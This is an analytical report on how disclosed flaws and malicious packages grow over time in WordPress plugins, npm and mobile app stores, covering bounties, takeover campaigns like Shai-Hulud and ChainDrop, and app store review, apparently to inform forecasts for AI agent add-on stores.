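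The count also depends on whether a database records a flaw in shared code once or once for every plugin that uses the code. In 2023, a single flaw in Freemius, a software library that many plugin authors build into their products, left 1,248 plugins vulnerable. Patchstack recorded an entry for each plugin, whereas the CVE list gives such a flaw one number. Those entries made up 21% of Patchstack's total for the year. Without them, the 2023 total is 4,700, only 4% above the 2022 total, which an earlier Freemius flaw had also inflated by an amount Patchstack didn't give. Anyone counting flaws in agent add-ons will face the same choice when add-ons share a library.

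### More plugins or more searching

The number of plugin flaws disclosed per year rose thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025. The free directory at WordPress.org held 60,000 plugins throughout, give or take a few thousand, so yearly disclosures rose from roughly 1.4 per 100 plugins to more than 17. These rates are rough because the flaw counts also include paid plugins sold elsewhere.

The formula depends on arrivals, and a directory can add many plugins without growing if it removes just as many. But for arrivals alone to explain a thirteenfold rise in disclosures, they would have had to rise about thirteenfold too, with mass removals every year to offset them. New versions of existing plugins also introduce flaws, without changing the directory's size.

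Abandoned plugins are better evidence that much of the rise came from searching old code, because they get no new code. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security in 2025* (2025) reports that WordPress.org removed 1,614 plugins and themes it describes as abandoned in 2024, after nobody fixed their reported flaws. If each had at least one flaw in that year's count, they accounted for at least a fifth of it. In 2022, Patchstack referred only 147 cases to the WordPress team, and 87 of those ended in removal.

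### When bounties and numbering authorities arrived

A bug bounty is a payment for a valid report of a flaw. Patchstack opened a bounty programme for WordPress plugins in 2021 and began receiving reports that April (Patchstack, *State Of WordPress Security In 2021*, 2022). Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan, another WordPress flaw database, all became CVE numbering authorities during 2021. From then on, researchers could report a plugin flaw to a specialist firm and get a CVE number from it, which helps build a reputation. Wordfence added bounties in late 2023.

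| Year | Growth, WPVulnerability | Growth, Patchstack | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 131% | about 130% | Three WordPress firms become numbering authorities; Patchstack opens bounties |
| 2022 | 137% | 228% | Flaw in the Freemius library |
| 2023 | 29% | 31% | Another Freemius flaw, with 1,248 entries |
| 2024 | 23% | 34% | First full year of Wordfence bounties |
| 2025 | 30% | 42% | Patchstack targets paid plugins |

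The yearly count jumps in 2021 after two flat years. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from the yearly totals how much each contributed. Bounties can't have been the only cause, because the rise began before Patchstack's programme had run for long. Wordfence and WPScan's *2021 Mid Year WordPress Security Report* (2021) says WPScan counted 602 flaws from January to June, compared with 514 in all of 2020, and attributes the increase to researchers spending more time on WordPress.

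Bounties explain at most a quarter of the even larger jump in 2022, when Patchstack's total rose by 3,146 and its bounty hunters reported 748 flaws. A bigger part came from cross-site request forgery, a type of flaw that lets a malicious page trigger actions on a site where the victim is logged in. Patchstack's count of these rose from about 150 to 1,331, which it says is because they are easy to find and the Freemius flaw was one of them.

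The sources of reports changed in 2024 as one would expect from a new bounty programme, although total growth was unremarkable. Patchstack accounted for 73% of new entries in 2023 and 52% in 2024. Based on its totals, disclosures from everyone else therefore rose from about 1,600 to about 3,800. Wordfence alone handled about 3,400 flaws in 2024 by its own count. Some of its finders had probably moved over from WPScan, whose numbers fell sharply, so not all of this was new searching. Patchstack's own bounty programme also grew, from 2,634 valid reports in 2023 to 4,853 in 2024. Excluding the 1,248 Freemius entries from the 2023 total raises 2024 growth from 34% to 69%, which is a jump in the year after Wordfence's bounties began.

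The increase in 2025 came partly from a decision to search paid plugins, which researchers had largely ignored because they couldn't easily get the code. Patchstack ran a project on these plugins and received 1,983 valid reports for paid or partly paid products, according to its *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026). That is equivalent to 59% of the year's increase, although Patchstack would have received some such reports without the project.

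Patchstack paid $16,050 in bounties in all of 2022, or about $21 a report. In August 2024 it paid $16,400 for a single flaw in LiteSpeed Cache, a plugin with six million installs. Patchstack credits that payment with drawing other researchers to the plugin, and researchers reported five high-severity flaws in it that year. A single large payment can therefore lead to a burst of reports that no model fitted to the plugin's earlier flaws would predict.

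Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied bounty programmes outside WordPress, on the platform HackerOne, and found that the chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy bugs remain. This suggests that a large plugin store suits bounty hunters because it always has code that nobody has examined, so a finder who exhausts one plugin can move to the next.

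### WordPress core as a comparison

New plugins don't add to WordPress core's vulnerability count, and people seem to have searched core for bugs at a steady rate for about a decade. *Más de 3000 informes de seguridad en 2026* (Casares, 2026) reports that core's HackerOne programme received 20 to 30 reports a month. Disclosed core flaws fell from 53 in 2020 to 14 in 2024, while plugin flaws rose tenfold. Patchstack counted fewer core flaws, 7 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, and considered none of them a widespread threat.

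Core has one large team with its own security process, whereas plugin authors range from companies to people working in their spare time. HackerOne received 450 reports in July 2026 and 773 in August, and the year's total passed 3,000 by the start of November. By 21 November the database listed 84 core flaws for 2026, more than for the previous three years combined. A forecaster in 2025 might reasonably have concluded that core had almost no findable flaws.

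One of the new discoveries was wp2shell, a pair of flaws that together let an attacker take over a site without logging in. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) describes it as the first critical core flaw of its kind in nearly a decade. *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI helped find it. The next security release fixed 12 more flaws, and WordPress thanked Anthropic and the security firm Aikido, among others, for finding them.

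The core count rose nearly fivefold in a year, and new add-ons can't explain the increase. Reports rose far more than confirmed flaws did. There was roughly one published flaw for every 36 reports, and many of the rest were presumably duplicates, mistakes or cases still waiting for review. To predict confirmed flaws from the number of reports, a forecaster would also need to know what fraction of reports are real.

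Searching plugins for flaws has also become easier. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in a plugin used by more than 40,000 sites. It took him six hours with two free AI models. Wordfence (2026) counted 167 contributing researchers in the week of 6 to 12 July 2026, while about 130 took part in Patchstack's bounty programme in all of 2023.

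Serious flaws make up a growing share of reports, so there is no sign here that finders are running out of them. WPVulnerability found that 44% of scored flaws in 2026 were critical or high severity, up from 29% in 2024, and that 77% required no action from a victim, up from 55%. The severity mix also depends on what bounty programmes pay for, and Wordfence designed its programme to attract high-impact reports.

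### Flaws without a fix

According to Patchstack, 33% of the flaws disclosed in 2024 had no fix when they became public, as did 46% of those disclosed in 2025. Its earlier figures cover only critical flaws, so they aren't directly comparable. In 2021, 29% of plugins with critical flaws received no patch, and in 2022 about 26% of critical flaws never received one.

The increase from 33% to 46% could have happened without developers becoming slower, because finders who turn to abandoned plugins add flaws that nobody is there to fix. Wordfence's figures also move in the opposite direction. Its *Quarterly WordPress Threat Intelligence Report* for the third quarter of 2025 lists 1,857 flaws disclosed and 950 still unpatched at the end of the quarter. The edition for the first quarter of 2026 lists 2,738 disclosed and 747 unpatched. If each unpatched figure covers only that quarter's disclosures,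 the unpatched share fell from 51% to 27% in six months. Wordfence checks at the end of the quarter and Patchstack on the day of disclosure, so developers have longer to respond before Wordfence counts a flaw as unpatched.

For themes, the add-ons that control a site's appearance, WPVulnerability found no fix for 740 of the 1,107 flaws disclosed in 2026.

### What outsiders can check

Patchstack and Wordfence both sell protection against the flaws they count, and each advertises itself as the leading source of information about them. A high count makes their products look necessary, but both companies say the rise comes largely from more searching. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) adds that the rise doesn't necessarily mean more risk for most site owners.

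Outsiders can check a good deal of the flaw data. Wordfence publishes its database as a free feed, and anyone can match its entries against public CVE records. For a free plugin, a programmer can download the affected version, test whether the flaw is real and see whether a later version fixes it. Checking a paid plugin usually means buying it, which matters more now that paid plugins account for 29% of the reports Patchstack receives. WPVulnerability can help spot gaps between databases, but it collects what others publish, so it would repeat their mistakes.

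The companies' figures on attacks are much harder to verify. Wordfence says its firewall blocked or logged 9.1 billion requests in the first quarter of 2026, but only Wordfence can see that traffic. Patchstack used its own scoring system to estimate that 17% of the flaws found in 2025 were likely targets for mass attacks. A forecaster can use the WordPress disclosure counts with some confidence after deciding how to count shared code, but would have to rely on the companies' claims about how many of those flaws attackers exploit.

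## npm: how attackers begin to publish harmful packages

The WordPress record consists mostly of unintentional flaws. On npm, the JavaScript package registry that opened in January 2010, researchers have also tracked harmful packages that attackers published deliberately. Counts of the two follow different patterns.

### How a package reaches people who never chose it

A package is a folder of reusable code. Its package.json file lists its dependencies, the other packages it needs. When a developer installs a package, npm also downloads its dependencies, then their dependencies, and so on. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) observed that anyone with an account could publish a package with one command and no check of the code.

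Suppose a package called chart-maker depends on colour-tools, which depends on a ten-line package called hex-names. Colour-tools asks for hex-names version ^1.2.3, which in npm's notation means any version from 1.2.3 up to but not including 2.0.0. An attacker steals the password of hex-names's maintainer and publishes version 1.4.1. Because npm picks the highest version in the range, the next person to install chart-maker gets the attacker's code, even though nobody has changed chart-maker or colour-tools.

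A harmful package may attack victims before they run the program, because packages can include install scripts, which are commands that run automatically during installation, for example to compile code. npm has traditionally run the install scripts of every dependency too. Developers can protect themselves with a lock file, which keeps each dependency at an exact version, but they then miss security fixes until they update the file.

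Zimmermann and colleagues mapped the dependencies among 676,539 packages up to April 2018. The average package brought in about 80 others, written by about 40 maintainers (the people with the right to publish new versions). Direct dependencies had risen only from 1.3 per package in 2011 to 2.8 in 2018, but each dependency can bring in several more, so indirect ones multiply. By 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015.

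The team also picked maintainers one at a time, always taking the one who added the most new packages, and found that 20 of them could reach more than half of npm. A better search might find a smaller group with the same reach. However, the map links package names and ignores versions, so it includes packages pinned to a safe version of the dependency.

### From the first flaw report to the first worm

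| Date | Event | npm's age |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Oldest disclosed flaw in an npm package | 1 year 5 months |
| By September 2016 | Harmful version of rpc-websocket, an abandoned package | at most 6 years 8 months |
| July 2017 | First burst of harmful packages in the crossenv campaign | 7 years 6 months |
| July 2018 | Takeover of eslint-scope | 8 years 6 months |
| September 2018 | Harmful code enters event-stream | 8 years 8 months |
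| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud, the first self-spreading worm on npm | 15 years 8 months |
| March 2026 | Takeover of axios | 16 years 2 months |
| June 2026 | Takeover of at least 32 Red Hat packages | 16 years 5 months |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop worm | 16 years 7 months |

The 2011 date comes from *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 2,118 npm reports collected by the security company Snyk. The rpc-websocket date follows from *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020), which found that the harmful version was available for 1,216 days before anyone reported it. The collection was last updated on 27 January 2020, so the attacker must have published that version by late September 2016.

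The first known attack came at most about five years and three months after the first flaw report, and the first known burst came when npm held roughly 600,000 packages. The true delay may have been much shorter, since hardly anyone was looking for harmful packages in the early years and rpc-websocket went unnoticed for more than three years. Either way, forecasters can't apply npm's delay to agent stores. ClawHub's automated review had labelled 206 skills malicious within five months of the store's opening, when it had about a ninth as many listings as npm had in 2017.

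In 2018, attackers took over packages that people already used. In July, someone used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish a version of eslint-scope, a component of a popular code-checking tool, that tried to send users' local files to a remote server. The event-stream attacker asked the original developer for control of the package, which had about 1.5 million downloads a week, and the developer agreed. In September, the attacker added a new dependency, flatmap-stream, containing encrypted code. The decryption key was the description of one particular package, so the code worked only inside that package, where it tried to steal bitcoin. People discovered it in November. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that 1,165 other packages had at least as much reach as event-stream.

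Shai-Hulud automated the takeovers. It searched infected machines for access tokens, which let software publish without a password, and used them to infect other packages the victims maintained. Later attackers copied the method, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The 2026 attacks used several routes. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports that on 31 March an attacker published two harmful versions of axios, a widely used tool for web requests, from its lead maintainer's account. On 1 June attackers used an employee's GitHub account to get into the Red Hat packages, which together had about 80,000 weekly downloads. On 11 July a harmful version of the jscrambler package appeared. Its install script stole cloud passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and settings for AI coding tools, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler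 npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026).

Estimates of ChainDrop's size differ. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* (2026) lists 384 packages and 1,136 harmful versions found by 4 August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports just over 400 packages. The figure in TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* may be a count of versions, since it is much closer to Endor Labs' version count than to its package count.

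### How long flaws and attacks go unnoticed

Accidental flaws in npm packages usually stay hidden for years. A 2018 study of 399 npm vulnerability reports by Alexandre Decan and colleagues found long delays between the release of flawed code and the disclosure of the flaw. A later study by Zerouali, Decan and colleagues used the larger Snyk collection. For flaws disclosed after April 2017 in npm packages still receiving updates, the median time from the first affected release to disclosure was 31.5 months. This figure excludes flaws that haven't been found yet, so the typical flaw stays hidden longer.

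The median also mixes accidental flaws with attacks. Reports rated critical had a median of 3.1 months, compared with 44.5 months for those rated high. In the full Snyk collection, 345 critical reports concerned harmful packages, while the next nine most common types together accounted for 44. The critical reports were probably faster mainly because people notice an attack sooner than a mistake. Without the harmful packages, the median for accidental flaws would be closer to four years.

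Ohm and colleagues studied 174 harmful packages published between November 2015 and November 2019 on npm and its counterparts for Python and Ruby. The packages were available for an average of 209 days, and a median of 67, before anyone reported them publicly. The sample probably over-represents long-lived packages. Registries delete harmful packages, so the team had to look for copies in mirrors and archives, and found only 109 of the 374 npm packages they had identified. A package that npm deleted within hours would have been less likely to be copied.

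Takeovers of popular packages end much sooner. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 takeovers, from eslint-scope to axios, ten on npm and two on Python's registry. The 41 harmful releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most two and a half days where the removal time is known.

Detection has probably improved since 2019, but much of the gap between 67 days and three hours comes from differences between the packages being compared. In Ohm's collection, 61% of the packages imitated the names of other packages and relied on typing mistakes to find victims. A takeover reaches thousands of people immediately, including some who inspect what they install. Obscure attacks can still last a long time. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight packages that began in August 2023 and was still running more than three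 years later.

### Why attackers publish in campaigns

An attacker writes the harmful code once and sets up one server to receive what it steals. Publishing the same code under another name then costs almost nothing. A simple formula for the profit from a campaign is

profit = n(rTv − c) − F

where n is the number of packages, r is installs per package per day, T is the number of days each package stays available, v is the average value of an install to the attacker, c is the cost of publishing one more package, and F is the cost of preparation.

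Suppose preparation costs $2,000, each package costs $1 to publish, and an install is worth $1 on average because most machines contain little worth stealing. A package that gets 10 installs a day and lasts five days brings in $50. At that rate, an attacker loses money on a single package, breaks even with 41, and makes a profit of $17,600 with 400. If npm removed each package after one hour, it would bring in only about 42 cents, less than it cost to publish, so publishing more packages would increase the loss.

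A takeover could still pay, because a package with a million installs a day gets about 125,000 in three hours, worth $125,000 at the same rate. (The real figure would be lower, because a thief can't use that many stolen passwords before their owners change them.) Faster removal therefore drives out the small imitators first and gives attackers more reason to target popular packages.

The formula also favours publishing everything at once. Packages that share code are easy to find once someone has caught the first, so an attacker who spreads them over months risks having the later ones removed soon after publication. Ohm and colleagues found that 90% of their packages belonged to clusters linked by shared code or dependencies. The largest was the crossenv campaign, whose attacker published 11 packages within 15 minutes on 19 July 2017 and another 25 within half an hour on 1 August. The same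 pattern appeared on 28 and 29 May 2026, when one attacker using three aliases published the 33 packages described in Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026). The attacker copied the names of companies' internal packages, hoping that developers' tools would fetch the public versions by mistake.

A worm also makes takeovers easier. Each stolen publishing token lets the attacker publish to another maintainer's packages without further work, and those packages can yield more tokens. The outbreak grows as long as each infected maintainer leads, on average, to more than one other infected maintainer before npm removes the packages or cancels the tokens.

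Nothing in the formula runs out, which is the main difference from flaws. Fixing a flaw leaves one fewer to find, but after npm deletes a harmful package, the attacker can publish the same code under a new name. Publishing slows only if attacks become less profitable, and several trends suggest they will become more profitable. More installs raise r, and AI can reduce the cost of preparation. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a North Korean group to the year's surge in attacks and warned that generative AI was helping the group disguise harmful packages.

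Attackers may also gain more from each install than they used to. TechRadar's *How open-source malware is re-targeting UK supply chains*, an opinion piece from August 2026, describes a move from mining cryptocurrency on victims' computers to stealing credentials. But theft was already the most common aim in Ohm's collection, where 55% of packages tried to copy data and only 3% mainly sought direct financial gain. Another 34% downloaded further code whose purpose was often unknown, so mining may have been more common than those figures suggest. A stolen credential clearly gives attackers more reach than before, since a single publishing token can now start a worm.

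### Steady attackers, uneven totals

Databricks, a data and AI company, provides the best recent test of whether harmful publishing follows a smooth curve. Its researchers confirmed about 5,400 harmful npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. They accepted a detection by their own scanner only if another source supported it. Monthly totals varied fifteenfold, and one campaign produced 78% of August's harmful versions. But when the researchers counted each campaign as one actor, the rate was steady relative to the number of packages published on npm.

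A longer record shows the same concentration. Santos-Grueiro searched every npm malware notice in GitHub's advisory database from April 2023 to 27 September 2026 for established packages that attackers had taken over, and found 1,654, from 33 incidents. Seventeen of these incidents were waves, in which at least three packages were hit in quick succession, and they account for all but 16 of the packages. Incidents occurred at a rate of between nine and ten a year, and the waves averaged 96 packages each. A forecaster who predicted the number of incidents perfectly could still be wrong several times over about the number of packages, because one attack the size of ChainDrop affects more packages than many smaller attacks combined.

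Older reports of vulnerabilities in npm packages came in bursts. Almost half of the 609 advisories that Zimmermann and colleagues studied came from two campaigns by people looking for flaws, one of which produced 141 advisories in January 2017 about packages that downloaded files over unencrypted connections. Zerouali and colleagues found that an exponential curve explained 96% of the variation in npm's running total of reports up to 2020, compared with 85% for a straight line, but running totals are easy to fit even when reports arrive unevenly.

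Harmful packages also make up a growing share of apparent flaw counts. They were 19% of the npm reports that Zerouali and colleagues studied. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) puts their share at 49%, with 3,893 reports. The two studies may have used different sources, but a forecaster who treats every npm report as a flaw would be fitting one curve to two unrelated processes.

Security companies report far more harmful packages than academic collections contain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* reports that Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025 across npm and other registries. Five academic collections listed in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) hold about 5,000 harmful npm versions in total, covering 2020 to 2024 and including any duplicates. The gap is too wide to be explained by researchers having to recover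 deleted packages before they can study them, though this does keep their collections small.

Bulk spam probably explains much of the apparent surge in harmful npm packages. In November 2025 Amazon reported more than 150,000 npm packages published to collect cryptocurrency rewards from a scheme called tea.xyz. They cluttered the registry but didn't steal anything from people who installed them. BriefGlance's *JFrog Report Reveals Surge in Software Supply Chain Attacks* gives the security company JFrog's latest annual count as 177,000 new harmful packages and the growth on npm as 451%. If both figures describe npm, the previous year's count was about 32,000. If the 177,000 also included the tea.xyz packages, removing them would leave at most 27,000, a slight fall from the previous year.

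Other growth figures differ just as much. ReversingLabs, another security company, found a 73% rise in harmful open-source packages in 2025, according to Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* (2026). Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 14 campaigns in all of 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026, across several registries. Phoenix's whole collection contains 657 harmful versions, fewer than Endor Labs found in ChainDrop alone, so the rise may partly reflect which attacks Phoenix chose to record.

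Package counts are also a poor guide to exposure. Taken-over packages made up 7% of the Databricks collection but more than 99% of its downloads. The download share also needs correcting, because it is based on each package's monthly downloads, and a harmful version may be available for only a few hours. If taken-over packages had exactly 99% of the downloads, and their harmful versions were online for 3.1 hours while the attackers' own packages stayed up all month, taken-over packages would account for about 30% of harmful installs. The published share is higher than 99%, so the true figure could be well above 30%, but monthly downloads alone aren't enough to calculate it.

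### What npm changed, and how long it took

npm's defences against takeovers came slowly at first. GitHub, which owns npm, began requiring a second login step from the maintainers of the 100 most depended-on packages in February 2022. That was three months after attackers took over two popular packages, coa and rc, but three and a half years after the eslint-scope attack. In 2023 npm added provenance, a signed record of the source code and automated build behind a release. Trusted publishing followed in 2025 and lets a registered build system publish without a long-lived token. In December 2025, about three months after Shai-Hulud first appeared, npm cancelled its old long-lived tokens.

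Attackers soon shifted from looking for npm tokens to targeting the build systems that were supposed to replace them. In the Databricks data, the share of harmful packages looking for npm tokens peaked at 22% in March 2026 and was below 5% from May. In June, attackers used trusted publishing to republish all of one company's packages in a day. Santos-Grueiro's census includes 119 harmful versions released through the projects' own trusted publishers. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another package from that September, which had valid provenance because its signature correctly identified the build system the attackers had compromised.

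Tokens also remain a weakness. Developers can still create 90-day tokens that skip the second login step, according to OffSeq's *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider*. Endor Labs found that ChainDrop typically spread through stolen publishing tokens.

Some protection now comes from the tools developers use to install packages. In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier releases. Santos-Grueiro found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the 41 harmful releases in the reconstructed takeovers. The rule also blocked installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of a single legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

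A simple waiting period did better. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41, and waiting a week would have kept out 40. Waiting works only if someone else finds the harmful code in the meantime, which is likely for a package with millions of users. It would help much less against the obscure imitations in Ohm's collection, half of which lasted more than two months.

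## Mobile app stores: how review before publication limits harmful apps

npm let anyone publish without a check. The two main phone app stores opened in July and October 2008, and only one of them followed the same policy. Apple reviewed every app before listing it in the App Store. Google let developers add apps to Android Market, now Google Play, without approval. Security experts criticised Google for not screening apps as Apple did, as Silicon UK reported, but the open policy helped the store grow. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three-paper Thursday*, a post on a Cambridge University security blog, developers added more than 450,000 apps in three years, and Android became the leading target of mobile malware.

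In 2008, iPhones accepted apps only from Apple's store, whereas Android users could choose to allow apps from elsewhere, so comparing the two launches does not isolate the effect of review. Apple's yearly figures cover rejections, removals and downloads but not the share of downloads that prove harmful, so most of the useful measurements come from Android.

### What reviewers can and can't see

Apple uses human reviewers and machine learning to check new apps and updates against its rules. In 2025 it rejected 2,093,244 of 9,100,620 submissions, or 23%, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. Most of these rejections probably had little to do with attackers. Apple cited its performance rules, which cover problems such as crashes, 1,354,418 times and its safety rules 151,159 times, and one submission can break several rules. It later approved 387,087 submissions that it had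 first rejected. The safety figure doesn't cover every kind of harmful app, because Apple puts its rules on privacy and copycat apps under other headings.

Reviewers see an app only as it is when they check it. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company removed nearly 59,000 apps that developers had submitted as ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, and then altered after approval to commit fraud. That is equivalent to 35% of all the apps Apple removed that year.

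In February 2012, Google announced Bouncer, an automated service that scanned its app store for harmful apps but still didn't make developers wait for approval (Lockheimer, 2012, *Android and Security*). Google ran every app on a simulated phone, watched for suspicious behaviour and compared the app with known malware, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'Bouncer' tasked with taking on Android malware*. Google also checked new developer accounts for repeat offenders.

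A simulated run reveals only what the app does during the run. In 2011 researchers found an app called Angry Birds Cheater that sent its list of permissions to a remote server and then downloaded extra code, which could report the user's browsing history. The researchers caught it because the server sent the code while they were watching, but an attacker could have held the code back until the app was on real phones.

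Google has since moved closer to Apple's approach. By 2018 it scanned every app before accepting it into Play. Google says it now runs more than 10,000 checks on each app, uses human reviewers as well as AI, and checks apps again after publication.

### The first Android malware

The first known malware for Android, FakePlayer, appeared in August 2010, 22 months after Android Market opened. DroidDream appeared in the official store in March 2011 and infected more than 260,000 users within 48 hours, before Google removed it. Google released a clean-up tool, and attackers promptly released a copy of it that contained malware.

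In *Dissecting Android Malware* (2012), Zhou and Jiang described 1,260 malware samples they had collected from official and unofficial stores and from other researchers. The table shows the running total.

| 2010 | Samples | 2011 | Samples | 2011 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 13 | January | 23 | June | 209 |
| September | 13 | February | 33 | July | 403 |
| October | 13 | March | 66 | August | 527 |
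| November | 14 | April | 66 | September | 678 |
| December | 18 | May | 115 | October | 1,260 |

By July 2011, the total number of samples had nearly doubled each month for three months. A forecaster who expected the doubling to continue would have predicted about 3,200 samples by October. One who waited until September and extended the latest month's growth would have predicted about 870, which was too low because 582 samples arrived in October alone.

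As with npm, the samples are unevenly distributed. Two groups of related malware, DroidKungFu and AnserverBot, account for 52% of them. Zhou and Jiang counted every distinct file as a sample, and 86% of the files were legitimate apps that attackers had repackaged with harmful code, so an attacker could add to the total by hiding the same code in another app. Some of the rise may also reflect more searching, since Zhou and Jiang took part in a large survey of app stores that May and June.

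### Official and unofficial stores in 2011

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Market*, by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, surveyed 204,040 free apps. The team first ruled out most of them based on the permissions they requested, then searched the rest for the behaviour of ten known malware families. They also looked for two signs of hidden code, and this way found two malware families that nobody had reported.

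Researchers found 32 harmful apps among 153,002 in the official store, or 0.02%. They found 179 among 51,038 in four unofficial stores, or 0.35%, with rates in individual stores ranging from 0.20% to 0.47%. Harmful apps were about 17 times as common in the unofficial stores.

Faster removal is a better explanation for this gap than review, because Google had no approval process at the time. Bouncer had been running for several months by February 2012, so it may not have started when the team collected the apps. Three months after Google removed DroidDream, the team found no copies in the official store but 12 in the unofficial ones. They also found 64 copies of another family, Geinimi, all in unofficial stores.

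The 0.02% is a minimum, because the scanner mostly looked for malware that researchers already knew about. It also measures listings rather than installs, and a few listings can reach many people in two days, as DroidDream's did.

### Why catches can rise while the risk falls

Google credited Bouncer with a 40% fall in malware downloads between the first and second halves of 2011. CRN's *Google Bouncer Tosses Malware From Android Market* noted that companies selling phone security software had meanwhile reported more malware in the store. Both claims could be true, because downloads of malware can fall while the number of malicious apps rises. The 40% fall is weak evidence that Bouncer worked, though, since DroidDream alone would have raised malware downloads in the first half.

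The chance that an install is harmful depends on four quantities:

rate = H(1 − q)m / I

In a hypothetical store, attackers submit H harmful apps and reviewers catch a share q of them. Each missed app gets an average of m installs before removal, and I is the total number of installs. Reviewers catch Hq apps, a formula that does not include m or I. Attackers double their submissions every year while review improves and the store grows.

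| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful apps submitted | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share caught | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Harmful apps caught | 800 | 1,800 | 3,800 |
| Harmful apps missed | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Installs per missed app | 500 | 500 | 600 |
| Harmful installs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
| All installs | 100 million | 200 million | 400 million |
| Harmful share of installs | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

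Catches rise almost fivefold over the three years. Harmful installs rise by 20%, but the chance that any one install is harmful falls by 70%.

Reviewers can also catch fewer harmful apps while the store becomes more dangerous. If they caught only 40% of harmful apps in year 3, they would catch 1,600, fewer than the year before. The 2,400 they missed would lead to 1.44 million harmful installs, or 0.36% of the total.

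*The evolution of android malware and android analysis techniques* (Tam, Feizollah and colleagues, 2017) reports that the security company McAfee had collected over six million samples of mobile malware by the end of 2014, 14% more than three months earlier. But fewer than 1% of Android devices had a harmful app installed that year, according to Google (2018).

Apple's and Google's latest counts moved in opposite directions. Apple's rejections rose from 1.9 million in 2024 to 2.09 million in 2025, and heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers* presents the rise as a sign of growing danger. Google blocked 2.28 million apps in 2023, 2.36 million in 2024 and 1.75 million in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*. Google also banned fewer developer accounts each year, from 333,000 in 2023 to 158,000 in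 2024 and about 80,000 in 2025.

Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reported Google's claim that its defences were deterring attackers. That may be right, but Google also expanded the checks that developers can run before submitting an app, so honest developers who fix a broken privacy link in advance no longer add to the number of blocked apps. Neither store's count shows how many harmful apps got through.

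### Google's rates of harmful installs

The figures below come from Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019), which reports rates of what Google calls potentially harmful applications on Android. These include spyware, phishing apps and apps that secretly send expensive text messages.

| Year | Harmful share of installs from Play | Harmful share of installs from elsewhere | Affected devices, Play only | Affected devices, other sources too |
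|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.04% | 3.32% | 0.05% | 0.74% |
| 2017 | 0.02% | 1.48% | 0.08% | 0.80% |
| 2018 | 0.04% | 0.92% | 0.08% | 0.68% |

Two measures of harm for the same store can move in opposite directions. From 2016 to 2017, the share of Play installs that were harmful halved, while the share of devices with a harmful app rose among those that installed apps only from Play. A device's risk also depends on how many apps its owner installs and how long a harmful app stays on the device.

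The rate appeared to double in 2018 because Google began counting click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements, as harmful. Without click fraud, the 2018 rate was 0.017%, which Google calculates as a 31% fall from the year before. Total installs from Play grew by 16%, so the number of harmful installs under the old definition fell by about a fifth.

Two other changes lowered the reported figures. Google began to count separately the apps that users want even though they weaken a phone's security, such as tools for removing the manufacturer's restrictions. These made up 0.11% of installs from outside Play, so including them would raise the 2018 figure only from 0.92% to about 1.03%. Google also stopped counting an app towards the device rates if the user had seen a warning and installed it anyway.

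Scanning on the phone explains some of the fall outside Play. In 2017 Google combined its existing scanners and some new features into Google Play Protect, which checks apps from every source. By Google's count, on-device protection stopped 59% of attempts to install harmful apps from outside Play in 2016 and 73% in 2018. The number of attempts also fell by 20% in 2018.

A low rate of harmful downloads can still mean many victims. Apple's store averaged 930 million first-time downloads a week in 2025, or about 48 billion over the year. If 0.04% of them were harmful, the same rate as on Google Play in 2018, that would be about 19 million harmful downloads.

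### Tracing unwanted apps to their source

Outside researchers found far more harmful or unwanted apps on Android phones than Google did. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) used records from 12 million devices running a security company's software between June and September 2019. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, and found that 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one. Stricter and looser thresholds gave results from 10% to 24%.

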